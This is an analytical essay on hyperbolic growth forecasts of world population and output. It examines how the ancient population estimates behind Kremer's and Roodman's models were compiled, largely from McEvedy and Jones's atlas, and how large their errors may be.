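# How Reliable Are the Ancient Population and Output Estimates Behind Hyperbolic Growth Forecasts?

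## The growth curve and the explosion date it implies

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises each year. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double, which is about 70 years at a steady 1 percent and about 20 at 3.5 percent. The same terms apply to world population. On the usual estimates, both GWP and population have grown enormously over the past twelve thousand years, and their growth has sped up. Since 1960 a handful of researchers have fitted curves to that acceleration, choosing the constants in an equation so that it passes as close as possible to the historical figures, and have then extended the curves into the future. Many of these curves reach infinity in a particular year, and in the best-known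 cases that year falls in this century.

A curve that heads to infinite output within a lifetime implies that growth far faster than today's is coming soon. Some forecasters take that implication seriously, though nobody expects output to become infinite. But most of the years the curve covers are from before anyone counted the world's people, let alone what they produced.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

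Under exponential growth, a quantity's growth rate stays the same however large it becomes, as with money in an account at fixed interest, so every doubling takes the same time. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size. Imagine two economies that both grow from size 1 in year 0 to size 2 in year 100. The first keeps doubling every 100 years, while each doubling of the second takes half as long as the one before.

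| Size | Exponential: year reached | Exponential: growth rate at that moment | Hyperbolic: year reached | Hyperbolic: growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.7% | 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.7% | 150 | 2% |
| 8 | 300 | 0.7% | 175 | 4% |
| 16 | 400 | 0.7% | 187.5 | 8% |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 0.7% | 199.8 | 512% |

For the first century the two economies are close in size. In year 50 the exponential one has a size of 1.41 and the hyperbolic one 1.33, a gap of about 6 percent. After year 100 they diverge quickly. The hyperbolic economy's doublings take 100 years, then 50, then 25, and because each takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit in before year 200. Its size therefore grows without limit as year 200 approaches, and the curve has no value at that date.

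### The growth equation

One equation covers both cases:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the population or the economy, t is time in years, and dy/dt is the amount that y gains per year. The constant s sets the general pace. B is the scale exponent. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, which makes the role of B easier to see:

growth rate = s·y^B

If B is 0, y^B equals 1 at every size, so the growth rate is always s and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy of twice the size grows at twice the rate, as in the table's hyperbolic economy. If B is 0.5, doubling the size multiplies the growth rate by about 1.4.

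Any B above 0, however small, makes the curve reach infinity at a finite date. Each doubling takes 1/2^B as long as the one before, so the doubling times shrink by a constant factor and their sum is finite. If B is 0, every doubling takes the same time and the sum has no limit. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the infinite series of doublings takes 200 years in total when B is 1, about 340 when B is 0.5, and nearly 1,500 when B is 0.1.

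Calculus gives the same result in one line. Starting from size y₀, the solution of the equation is

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

As time passes the bracket shrinks, and it hits zero when t equals y₀^(−B)/(s·B). Zero raised to a negative power is infinite. That moment is the explosion date. Because s·y₀^B is simply the growth rate at the start, the waiting time has a very short form:

years until explosion = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

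An economy growing at 1 percent a year with B at 0.5 has 1/(0.5 × 0.01) = 200 years left before the explosion date. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives the same figure in *Historical economic growth trends*. The group inferred a B of between 0.5 and 0.75 from GWP estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong. On a pure hyperbola, B and the curve's current growth rate determine the explosion date, so ancient figures can move it only by changing B or that growth rate.

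### Twelve thousand years of output

The series behind the best-known recent forecast comes from Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Roodman, then an economist at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put GWP at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and $73.6 trillion in 2019, measured in 1990 international dollars, each with the buying power of a US dollar in 1990. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's plain-language companion to the paper, explains that the 10,000 BCE figure is 4 million people times $400 each, the amount that the economic historian Angus Maddison took as a year's bare subsistence. The 2019 figure is 7.62 billion people times $9,663.

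So output grew about 46,000-fold. Population grew by a factor of 1,900 and output per person by a factor of 24, with most of that 24-fold increase coming after 1820. An estimate of ancient GWP is therefore very nearly a population estimate multiplied by a constant.

Average growth rates worked out from Roodman's figures look like this:

| Period | GWP at start and end (billions of 1990 international dollars) | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
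|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 to 2.0 | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 2.0 to 78 | 0.07% | 950 years |
| 1–1000 | 78 to 120 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1700 | 120 to 397 | 0.17% | 400 years |
| 1700–1870 | 397 to 1,128 | 0.6% | 110 years |
| 1870–1950 | 1,128 to 5,318 | 2.0% | 36 years |
| 1950–2000 | 5,318 to 36,806 | 3.9% | 18 years |
| 2000–2019 | 36,806 to 73,640 | 3.7% | 19 years |

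The first doubling in this series took more than 6,000 years and the latest took 19, so an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, cannot fit it. But the acceleration is not smooth. Growth in the first millennium CE was slower than in the five thousand years before it, and since 1950 the growth rate has stopped rising, although the economy has become almost fourteen times as large. A hyperbola has to fit all of these periods with a single value of B.

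### Von Foerster, Kremer and Roodman

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* whose title gave the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of past population, and it implied that world population would become infinite on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the curve required a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Each doubling time is roughly half the time then remaining before the forecast date, as in the invented economy above.

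The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster and his coauthors never believed in the doomsday and expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population in check first.

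The predicted day has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. By then the growth rate had long been falling. According to Roodman, it peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. People chose to have fewer children, which the equation could not represent. Because the forecast failed by missing this modern slowdown, even perfect figures for the Roman Empire would not have corrected it.

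Why should growth speed up with size in the first place? Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offered an economic reason and tested it on population figures going back to one million BCE. An invention costs the same to make however many people end up using it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, more people means more inventions, and technology improves at a rate proportional to population:

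growth rate of A = g·p

where A is the level of technology, p is population and g is research productivity per person. Kremer joined this to the old argument of Thomas Malthus that population expands until income per person falls back to a fixed level. On a fixed amount of land, output is A·p^α, with α below 1 because each extra pair of hands adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A·p^(α−1). For that to stay constant, population must grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

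growth rate of population = [g/(1−α)]·p

This is the growth equation with B equal to 1. But the value of B depends on the assumptions. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, Kremer's algebra gives a B of about two thirds. The theory makes a positive B plausible, but its size has to be estimated from data. Kremer's own regressions on population give a B of 1.03 in one version and 1.22 in another that stops at 1960, before birth rates fell.

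Roodman fitted output instead of population, arguing that output better measures a society's capacity to innovate, and used a diffusion model, in which random shocks at every moment affect later growth. The preferred fit has a B of 0.55 and a median explosion date of 2047, meaning that output has exploded by then in half of the futures the model allows. The 95 percent range is 16 years either side. Roodman also drew the simpler curve, without the shocks, that goes to infinity in the same year. On that curve, GWP reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion by the start of 2046.

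The 2047 date is so near in large part because the fitted curve implies faster growth than the world economy now has. Roodman's fitted constants imply that an economy of the size the world had in 2019 should be growing at about 7 percent a year. By the short formula, the explosion is then 1/(0.55 × 0.07), or roughly 26 years, away. In Roodman's own series, actual growth from 2018 to 2019 was 2.9 percent. With that rate and the same B, the wait is more than 60 years, and the explosion moves to the early 2080s. Roodman reported the same mismatch, noting that growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicts from earlier history.

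Roodman did not take the infinity literally either, since limits on energy and resources would intervene. One reading in the paper is that the curve indicates a direction, and that output may still rise enormously, most likely because of AI. These fits therefore matter to people forecasting the effects of AI. AI Impacts raises the possibility that, if slower population growth has held back the acceleration, machines that can replace human labor might restart it. Another speed-up also looks less far-fetched given a record in which growth has sped up many times over than it would given only two centuries of steady growth in the richest countries.

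Errors in the ancient figures could move the explosion date, and they could also leave the accelerating curve itself in doubt. Early figures affect the fitted B, so a wrong headcount for 5000 BCE can in principle shift a forecast about the 2040s. Either problem can occur without the other. A revision might move the date by decades while B stays far above zero, or the date might hardly change while the data remain too poor to distinguish a hyperbola from a few abrupt jumps between stretches of steady growth. Kremer granted that the population figures contain measurement error, but still saw little doubt that the growth rate has risen over human history. That is a weaker claim than saying growth was hyperbolic, and much weaker than predicting an explosion date.

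## How world population before 1900 was pieced together

Kremer's population series has figures for 38 dates between one million BCE and 1990. All 27 figures from 10,000 BCE to 1900 come from one reference book, McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy and Jones tried to give the population of every country, within its 1975 frontiers, at regular intervals from 400 BCE onward, and covered earlier periods more briefly. They expected academics to find the result irritating, since even in the 1970s nobody knew the population of many countries with any certainty.

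Full censuses are recent. Italy has taken them since 1861, the Dutch East Indies held its first proper one in 1905, and Mongolia did not hold one until 1956. For earlier dates, a compiler can adjust a count that a government made for another purpose, multiply a population density by an area, project a later population backwards at an assumed growth rate, or interpolate between two dates. Most of the old figures mix these methods.

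### Counts of households and citizens

Ancient governments counted the people they could tax or send to war. The oldest surviving Chinese figure, from 2 CE, is the number of households in the Han Empire, so a compiler has to multiply it by an average household size to estimate the population. Ten million households would mean 40 million people if the average household had four members, and 60 million if it had six. Some results survive from 21 Chinese counts between 2 CE and 1194, though in certain cases only the final total remains. McEvedy and Jones regard the Ming dynasty's count of 1393 as the first reliable one.

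Historians still disagree about which citizens the Roman census counted. According to *Roman population size* (Scheidel, 2007), Roman writers report tallies for 25 occasions between the early third and the late second century BCE, all between 137,000 and 395,000. The tally then reaches about 900,000 in 70/69 BCE and 4,063,000 in 28 BCE, under Augustus. Births alone cannot more than quadruple a population in 42 years, and new grants of citizenship explain only part of the jump. Either the earlier officials missed a great many people or Augustus's officials counted a different group.

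If Augustus added women and children to a count that had earlier covered only men of 17 and over, the four million people recorded were nearly all the citizens. With some allowance for people the officials missed, and with 1 to 1.5 million slaves, Italy would then have had about 5.5 to 6.5 million inhabitants. If the count still covered only men, it has to be multiplied by at least three to estimate the number of citizens, because men of that age make up a little under a third of a population with high mortality. Tenney Frank, who read the figures this way in 1924, placed 3.5 million of the men in Italy, estimated 10 million citizens there from that number, and added 4 million slaves. Elio Lo Cascio, the best-known recent defender of this reading, arrives at 15 to 16 million people in 14 CE.

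No ancient text mentions the change in counting practice that the lower figure requires. The higher figure is also hard to accept, because it makes Roman Italy about as populous as Italy was many centuries later. In *Counting Romans*, Hin (2009) proposes a middle reading, in which officials under Augustus counted citizens of any age or sex who were legally independent, meaning not under a father's authority. Whichever reading is right, nobody counted the slaves. Peter Brunt, whose book makes the standard case for the lower figure, put their number at 3 million, which Scheidel calls a pure guess.

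Even an exact count can leave the population uncertain by a factor of more than two. Chinese totals have a related problem. Scheidel takes the very large swings between early counts as a sign of how much the totals depended on the circumstances in which they were recorded.

Italy and Han China are also among the better-documented cases. McEvedy and Jones put world population in 1 CE at 170 million, with about a third of it in those two places. For most of the rest, there is no comparable count, even a disputed one.

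### Density times area

For 10,000 BCE there are no counts at all, and McEvedy and Jones began with gorillas, which live at about one per square kilometer. Early humans ate meat as well as plants. Only a few percent of the energy in food passes from one step of the food chain to the next, so a meat-eater needs far more land, and they set human density at a tenth of the gorilla's, or one person per 10 square kilometers of habitable ground. They then took the range of *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, to be the Old World south of latitude 50 north without Australia, about 68 million square kilometers, and supposed that a quarter of it was habitable:

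68 million km² × 1/4 × 1/10 per km² = 1.7 million people

They kept the same density for modern humans. By 10,000 BCE people had spread into the far north, Australia and the Americas, which roughly doubled their territory, and the climate had improved. They therefore estimated that the population had somewhat more than doubled, to nearly 4 million.

Kremer adopted this estimate of 4 million, and Roodman's GWP series starts from the same number. The estimate assumes that a quarter of the range was habitable and that humans lived at a tenth of the density of gorillas. Both assumptions are judgments, and the estimate is proportional to each, so it would double if half the range was habitable.

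McEvedy and Jones checked the density against modern hunter-gatherers, above all Aboriginal Australians. They used an estimate of a quarter of a million people in Australia before Europeans arrived, which the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown had published in 1930. That comes to about three people per 100 square kilometers, close to what the gorilla argument implies for land of all kinds. But they also relied on this estimate elsewhere. They assumed that Australia's population had stayed around a quarter of a million since 10,000 BCE, and they cited Australia in support of their figure for South-East Asia in 5000 BCE. An error in Radcliffe-Brown's number would therefore affect their figures for several regions.

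Farming raised population densities. McEvedy and Jones put the first European farmers at about one person per square kilometer, at least ten times the usual density for hunters. They put Egypt's habitable strip at 20 per square kilometer by 3000 BCE, or a million people. Compilers can use archaeology to date roughly when farming reached a place, but they have less evidence of how quickly the population grew afterwards. Agriculture spread across South-East Asia between 5000 and 3000 BCE, for example, yet McEvedy and Jones thought the expected tenfold increase took at least another 2,000 years.

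McEvedy and Jones sometimes inferred population from how advanced a society looked. Greeks of the thirteenth century BCE kept written accounts, and McEvedy and Jones were sure that Greece was also ahead of the rest of the Balkans in population, so they assigned it one million of the region's two million people. When writing disappeared from Greece, they supposed that the population had probably fallen. The inference is reasonable, but using these figures to explain why some societies advanced faster is partly circular, because the figures are partly based on how advanced the societies looked.

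### Running backwards and filling in

Where a later population is better known, a compiler can work back from it:

earlier population = later population / (1 + growth rate)^years

A backward projection of population depends mostly on the assumed growth rate. If a region had 10 million people in 1500, growth of 0.1 percent a year implies 6.1 million in the year 1000, and growth of 0.2 percent implies 3.7 million. McEvedy and Jones seldom wrote out such a calculation, but they reasoned this way. They put South-East Asia's population below two million until the last millennium BCE and called this a fair deduction from the trend in the historical period. They also used growth in some countries to estimate growth in others. Population doubled between 1000 and 1300 in most of the European countries with evidence, and they took that as strong evidence that it had doubled in the rest.

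A later researcher who calculates the growth rate between two such figures gets back the rate the compiler assumed. This matters little to a historian who only wants a rough population size, but those growth rates are the data for testing whether growth speeds up as population rises.

Filling the gaps between dates by interpolation adds no information either. Kremer's series has 50 million people in 1000 BCE and 100 million in 500 BCE. For 750 BCE, steady percentage growth gives 71 million and a straight line gives 75 million, but both figures are calculated from the two endpoints alone. If a researcher enters such points as observations, the series looks longer and smoother than the evidence justifies. A diffusion model like Roodman's estimates the size of history's random shocks from how output deviates from its expected path, so a stretch of interpolated values would look like centuries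 with almost no shocks.

### Italy in the atlas

More population figures survive for Roman Italy than for any other part of the classical world, so McEvedy and Jones's method is at its best there. The table lists their figures beside the evidence they had.

| Date | Population (millions) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3000 BCE | 0.5 | No counts |
| 2000 BCE | 1 | No counts |
| 1000 BCE | 2 | No counts |
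| 400 BCE | 4 | A few early Roman totals, which they dismissed as notional |
| 200 BCE | 5 | Roman citizen tallies |
| 1 CE | 7 | Roman citizen tallies |
| 6th century | about 3.5 | No reliable data |
| Late 13th century | 10 | City archives, from the 12th century on |

Italy's population figures are secure for the modern period. National censuses start in 1861, and for the centuries from 1500 they could use the work of Karl Julius Beloch, the German scholar who founded the subject, with his figures adjusted to Italy's present borders. For the Roman period they followed Brunt, who they wrote had reviewed and resolved the controversies over the tallies. They said they could chart the population with confidence from the late third century BCE to 14 CE. Almost thirty years later, Scheidel found the controversy still unresolved.

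About eleven centuries separate the last Roman tallies from the first city archives. McEvedy and Jones drew the population curve for this period from narrative history. It declines after the troubles of the third century, collapses after the barbarian invasions, and reaches its low point in the sixth century, when war, famine and plague coincided. Few historians would dispute the direction of these changes, but the depth of the trough is open to dispute because no count establishes it.

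Before Rome, the figures double exactly every thousand years. Half a million people on Italy's 300,000 square kilometers is 1.7 per square kilometer, a little above the density the atlas gives for early European farmers. McEvedy and Jones therefore probably used a density to set the starting population and an assumed growth rate to calculate the later figures. They introduced these numbers with "we can think in terms of", a phrase that recurs throughout the early parts of the book.

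Their rounding, however, suggests more precision than the evidence supports. They rounded populations below one million to the nearest 0.1 million, those between one and ten million to the nearest quarter of a million, and so on, up to the nearest 5 million for totals above 100 million. By that rule, Italy's 7 million in 1 CE means between about 6.9 and 7.1 million, but competing interpretations of the Roman tallies range from under 6 million to 16 million.

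McEvedy and Jones admitted most of this themselves. They explained that they had left out words like "around" and "maybe" because too many of them make tedious prose, and that the text therefore gives little indication of how reliable each number is. Their introduction ends, "But we haven't just pulled figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They called their treatment of the earlier periods hypothetical, and wrote that their fuzzy approaches usually produce an answer that is fairly certain to within an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.

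They also argued that common sense sets upper and lower limits that are often closer together than one might think, and that a century of research had taught historians a good deal about how densely nomads, early farmers and medieval peasants lived. These arguments justify the atlas as a reference book, but its figures aren't precise enough to reveal a change in growth from 0.03 to 0.07 percent a year.

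### The other compilers

Edward Deevey published coarse estimates of world population going back to one million BCE in *Scientific American* in September 1960, a few weeks before von Foerster's doomsday paper. According to Roodman, Deevey plotted them with both time and population on logarithmic scales, where they rise in three waves, for toolmaking, agriculture and industry. The points fall roughly on a line, which on those scales implies infinite population at about the present day.

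John Durand, a demographer at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed the rival estimates in 1974 and was more careful than most about their limitations. He proposed an "indifference range", within which there is no reason to prefer one figure to another. According to McEvedy and Jones, this range is a little over 10 percent either side of the estimate for the year 1000 and shrinks to under 2 percent for the twentieth century. For 10,000 BCE, Durand quoted three estimates, of 1–10 million, 2–10 million and 5–10 million.

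Jean-Noël Biraben, a French historical demographer, covered the years from 400 BCE to 1970 in a short 1980 paper. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a survey of the available datasets, calls the method of the much longer atlas educated guesswork. The U.S. Census Bureau lists Biraben's and Durand's totals alongside several others. Even for 1900, the totals in its table range from 1,550 million to 1,762 million.

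HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, was built for researchers who model climate and land use, and who need to know where people lived as well as how many there were. Klein Goldewijk (2005) mapped population from 1700 to 2000 for models of global change, and version 3.2 of the database, from 2017, reaches back to 10,000 BCE. The maps need a value for every place at every date, so for the centuries before censuses HYDE uses country totals from earlier compilers, including McEvedy and Jones, and interpolates between them. Its early totals are therefore largely the same as theirs, although the spatial detail is new.

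### Why the compilers agree

The various estimates of world population look similar for the last thousand years. McEvedy and Jones compared seven series published between 1936 and the 1970s. The totals for 1750 range from 694 to 791 million, and the three series that go back to the year 1000 put the population then at between 270 and 280 million. McEvedy and Jones thought this agreement justified some confidence.

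Agreement between population estimates would be evidence of their accuracy if the compilers had worked separately. Independent estimates err in different directions, so when several are close together, the true figure is probably nearby. If one compiler copies another, the second figure adds no evidence, and any error in the first appears in both.

Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, traced the consensus on world population since 1650 to Walter Willcox, an American statistician. He established it in the first half of the twentieth century from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century work, most of it German. Alexander Carr-Saunders and Durand then supported and modified his figures, and United Nations publications endorsed them. Caldwell and Schindlmayr found the underlying data surprisingly insecure. They add that Willcox wanted to demonstrate growth in the seventeenth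 century, as evidence of what European expansion had done for the world, and that this probably made him too ready to accept estimates with little basis. Later compilers extended the series back two thousand years or more but did little to change the consensus.

The first guesses at a world total came earlier still, from the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli, who proposed 900 million in 1661, and the English statistician Gregory King, who proposed 600 million in 1696. Both figures covered the four known continents, and both men added another 100 million for an undiscovered southern continent. King's 600 million is very close to the 612 million that McEvedy and Jones give for 1700, but his figures for individual continents match much less well. He had 95 million people in Africa and 65 million in the Americas, where McEvedy and Jones have 61 million and 13 million. The totals are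 close because his low figure for Asia offsets these differences.

Population estimates for Africa remained guesswork the longest. McEvedy and Jones compared their figures with the tables that the statistician Otto Hübner began publishing in 1851. The two sets of figures agree closely on Europe and Asia from the start and on the Americas from 1870, but on Africa only from 1910. Caldwell and Schindlmayr also consider the African figures before 1900 the most suspect part of the consensus, and they see little hope of reliable estimates for dates before the eighteenth century.

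Researchers have kept borrowing population estimates since 1978, now usually from the atlas. Maddison used it to fill gaps in his own population tables. What We Owe the Future reports that the Italian demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci took world totals from Biraben. According to Scheidel, Bruce Frier, a historian of Rome, took his estimate of 45.5 million people in the empire in 14 CE largely from the atlas, with some adjustments, so it does not independently confirm the atlas's figure. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, copied Kremer's series into a model of economic growth and noted only that Kremer had taken it from various sources, so a reader can no longer see which figures began as counts and which as guesses.

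DeLong (1998) plotted eight population series on one chart and warned that their agreement does not mean that they are correct, "just that they are the same". The eight included both Kremer's series and the atlas from which Kremer had taken most of it.

The one large exception to this agreement is the estimate for 1 CE. Durand quoted five authorities with figures between 256 and 300 million or a little more. McEvedy and Jones proposed 170 million, about 100 million below the consensus and well outside Durand's indifference range. They said that their study of the Roman world had led them to this figure, and this was the period for which they had worked through the evidence province by province.

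### The paragraph behind Kremer's early figures

Kremer took his population figures for one million, 300,000 and 25,000 BCE from Deevey. His figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 come from McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History*, and most of the rest come from United Nations yearbooks.

Joining population series from different authors can create false growth if one author's figures run consistently higher than another's, and Kremer took care to avoid this. Deevey estimated 3.34 million people in 25,000 BCE. Joining that figure directly to McEvedy and Jones's 4 million in 10,000 BCE would give average growth of 0.0012 percent a year. Kremer instead used the growth rate within Deevey's own series, 0.0031 percent, which implies that Deevey had about 5.3 million people at the later date. Two compilers' choices for the same prehistoric interval can therefore imply growth rates that differ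 by more than a factor of two, even when their population figures look close.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel went looking for the evidence under the atlas figures. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reports that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE "ultimately derive from a single speculative paragraph". One passage in the atlas fits that description, the second paragraph of its closing overview of world population. There McEvedy and Jones describe growth before the Common Era as a series of steps, with the qualification "according to us", and refer the reader to a graph. The steps match Kremer's table closely:

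| Interval | Growth in the atlas's paragraph | Kremer's figures (millions) | Growth in Kremer's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000–4000 BCE | nearly 50% | 5 to 7 | 40% |
| 4000–3000 BCE | about 100% | 7 to 14 | 100% |
| 3000–2000 BCE | about 100% | 14 to 27 | 93% |
| 2000–1000 BCE | about 100% | 27 to 50 | 85% |
| 1000–500 BCE | one doubling | 50 to 100 | 100% |
| 500 BCE–1 CE | 70% | 100 to 170 | 70% |

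Elsewhere in the book, McEvedy and Jones give figures for separate continents that add up to about the same totals as those in the paragraph. For 3000 BCE they have a little over 2 million people in Europe, 10 million in Asia and just over 2 million in Africa, against a world total of 14 million. For 1000 BCE the three continents come to about 52 million, against a world total of 50 million. Garfinkel's description therefore understates the work that went into the totals. It does not understate the evidence by much, because the continental figures rest on the same densities and assumed growth as the early figures for Italy, and none of them are based on a census.

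One reader who replied to Garfinkel rejected most of the essay's other arguments but agreed with what the reply called its key point, that much of the historical data is made up, often with the help of the compiler's own model of how populations grow. The atlas supports this. McEvedy and Jones have world population doubling every thousand years from 4000 to 1000 BCE, which is steady exponential growth, and then every 500 years with the Iron Age. That acceleration is in Kremer's data because McEvedy and Jones thought it likely.

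The disputed figure for 1 CE is the clearest case of an estimate chosen partly to fit an expected curve. In an appendix on reliability, McEvedy and Jones give a second argument for their 170 million, besides their work on Rome. They write that it fits better than 300 million on the "exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". They suspected that Deevey had read his own figure for that year, 133 million, off his graph. World population grew by more than half over the next thousand years if it started at 170 million, but not at all if it started at 300 million. Kremer used the 170 million, so a test of whether growth has sped up over history includes a figure that McEvedy and Jones preferred partly because it fit a rising curve.

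## How large the errors in the population figures may be

Kremer was one of many economists who took population figures from McEvedy and Jones's atlas. Most of the others used it to compare countries, and its harshest critic, the Yale economic historian Timothy Guinnane, wrote with them in mind. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), he argues that results based on the atlas are unreliable. The *Journal of Economic History* published the final version of the paper in 2023. Guinnane blames the atlas's users more than its compilers, who were frank about how little they knew.

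### The case against the atlas

Economists treat the figures in McEvedy and Jones's atlas as data, though many are guesses. McEvedy and Jones wrote that they had almost nothing to go on for Germany before the late Middle Ages, that their Polish figures before the fourteenth century rest on general ideas about likely densities, and that there was no basis for calculating the Maghreb's population before the nineteenth century, yet they gave totals for all three. For Burma they had one count of houses, from 1783, and colonial censuses from 1871 on, but their series starts in 400 BCE. Guinnane calculated each country's growth in the atlas between the years 1 and 1000. Of 82 countries, 35 percent exactly double, and 63 percent change by a multiple of 50 percent. Real populations would not follow such round percentages so often, so McEvedy and Jones must often have picked the percentage first and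 worked out the population from it.

The atlas also omits what historians have learned since 1978. In 1981 E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield reconstructed England's population from records of births and deaths. In the atlas, the population of England and Wales grows by 0.26 percent a year from 1650 to 1700 and by 0.10 percent a year from 1700 to 1750. Wrigley and Schofield estimate a decline of 0.07 percent a year in the first period, followed by growth of 0.26 percent in the second. So even for one of the best-documented countries in the world, the atlas shows growth slowing when it was speeding up. Maddison did use some of the newer research, and changed 23 percent of the atlas's country figures for the year 1000 and 40 percent of those for 1500. Some of his changes were large, such as doubling Peru's population in 1000 and raising that of the future United States in 1500 by 125 percent.

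McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from what they believed about the local economy. For example, they kept Colombia's share of its region's population at two thirds until 1500 because of the farming conditions there. Economists then use these population figures as a proxy for the size of the economy, so the reasoning is circular. Maddison preferred McEvedy and Jones's African figures to older ones because they assumed "a more dynamic growth process", but neither he nor McEvedy and Jones had separate evidence about African economies. In an interview with the Long Now Foundation, Guinnane said that "all you get back from the econometric model is the assumption" that McEvedy and Jones had made.

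The atlas rounds large populations more coarsely than small ones, so its errors depend on the true value. Guinnane could detect this correlation in 72 to 94 percent of his simulations, depending on the year and the assumed pattern of rounding. It violates economists' usual assumption that measurement error is "classical", meaning that its size is unrelated to the true value. Classical error has predictable effects. In the outcome of a regression it adds noise without bias, and in an explanatory variable it pulls the estimated effect toward zero. Rounding also makes growth rates imprecise. The atlas has Portugal growing from 900,000 people in 1400 to 1.25 million in 1500, a rise of 39 percent, but those two entries are consistent with a rise of anywhere from about 20 to about 60 percent.

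Some economists then added to the errors by splitting regions into countries. The atlas divides Africa into 12 regions, but Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian's well-known study of whether the potato raised population in the Old World has 47 African countries. Economists can split a region by applying the countries' relative populations in 1950 to every earlier date, or by assuming that people lived at the same density throughout the region. For Malawi in 1500, the results differ by a factor of five. Guinnane tried both methods on the American states, whose populations were known, and for 1900 the median errors were 20 and 44 percent. Countries split from one region also share its growth rate, so splitting adds rows to a dataset but no information. When he removed the split African countries from the potato study, he could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The main effect in a paper by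 Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor stayed statistically significant without the split countries, although its size changed a great deal.

Users of the atlas had defended it in print before Guinnane wrote. Ashraf and Galor called it unparalleled and the standard source, which concerns the available alternatives rather than its accuracy. Nunn and Qian argued correctly that classical error in their outcome variable would not bias the result, but they gave no reason to think the error is classical, and the atlas's rounding rule shows that it isn't.

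Later work has mostly agreed with Guinnane. The historian Sean Manning, who recommends Guinnane's paper, sees little point in estimating world population in 6000 BCE when historians cannot agree on the population of the Americas in 1492. New research is possible for more recent dates. In *World population 1800-1938*, Federico and Tena-Junguito went back to first-hand sources and re-estimated the population of every polity in those years. They did so because they believed no continuous world series existed for the years before the First World War, and perhaps none for the years before 1950.

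### Which objections reach the world total

A hyperbola fitted to world population uses only the world total, which isn't affected by splitting Africa into 47 countries and is barely affected by rounding. The atlas has 97 usable entries for the year 1000. If rounding had shifted them all as far as possible in the same direction, the world total of 265 million would be wrong by about 9 million, or 3 percent. In practice, most of the rounding errors cancel out.

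The other objections also apply to the world total, which includes guesses, such as the one about Burma, and figures that later research has overturned. Totals are especially distorted when compilers base one country's population history on another's. McEvedy and Jones gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and gave Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800. If the figure for Iran is too low, the figure for Afghanistan is probably too low as well, and the two errors add up.

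Guinnane does not object to an article that cites the atlas only to support the assumption that long-run population growth was close to zero until fairly recently. For that purpose, the figures need to be accurate only to within a factor of several. Estimating how growth responded to population size requires much more accurate figures.

### Agreement among compilers and HYDE's error bands

Published world totals appear to agree more closely than one would expect from these criticisms. Roodman writes that they rarely disagree by more than 30 percent where they overlap. To check this, the table compares the lowest and highest figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's list of totals with the estimates and error bands in version 3.2 of HYDE, the land-use database. The HYDE figures come from *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017).

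| Year | Published totals (millions) | Highest ÷ lowest | HYDE estimate (millions) | HYDE band (millions) | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1–10 | 10 | 4.4 | under 0.01–8.9 | over 800 |
| 5000 BCE | 5–20 | 4 | 19 | 2–36 | 18 |
| 1 CE | 170–400 | 2.4 | 232 | 58–406 | 7 |
| 1000 | 254–345 | 1.4 | 323 | 176–568 | 3.2 |
| 1700 | 600–679 | 1.1 | 592 | 444–740 | 1.7 |
| 1800 | 813–1,125 | 1.4 | 943 | 802–1,086 | 1.4 |
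| 1900 | 1,550–1,762 | 1.1 | 1,643 | 1,561–1,725 | 1.1 |

The 30 percent figure is about right from the year 1000 on. It is too low for 1 CE, where the highest total is more than twice the lowest, and much too low for earlier dates. For several dates before 1 CE, the list has only one estimate, so there is nothing to compare it with. Even after 1000, the totals agree partly because of copying. According to *What We Owe the Future*, many fairly recent totals contain figures that are 40 to 100 years old.

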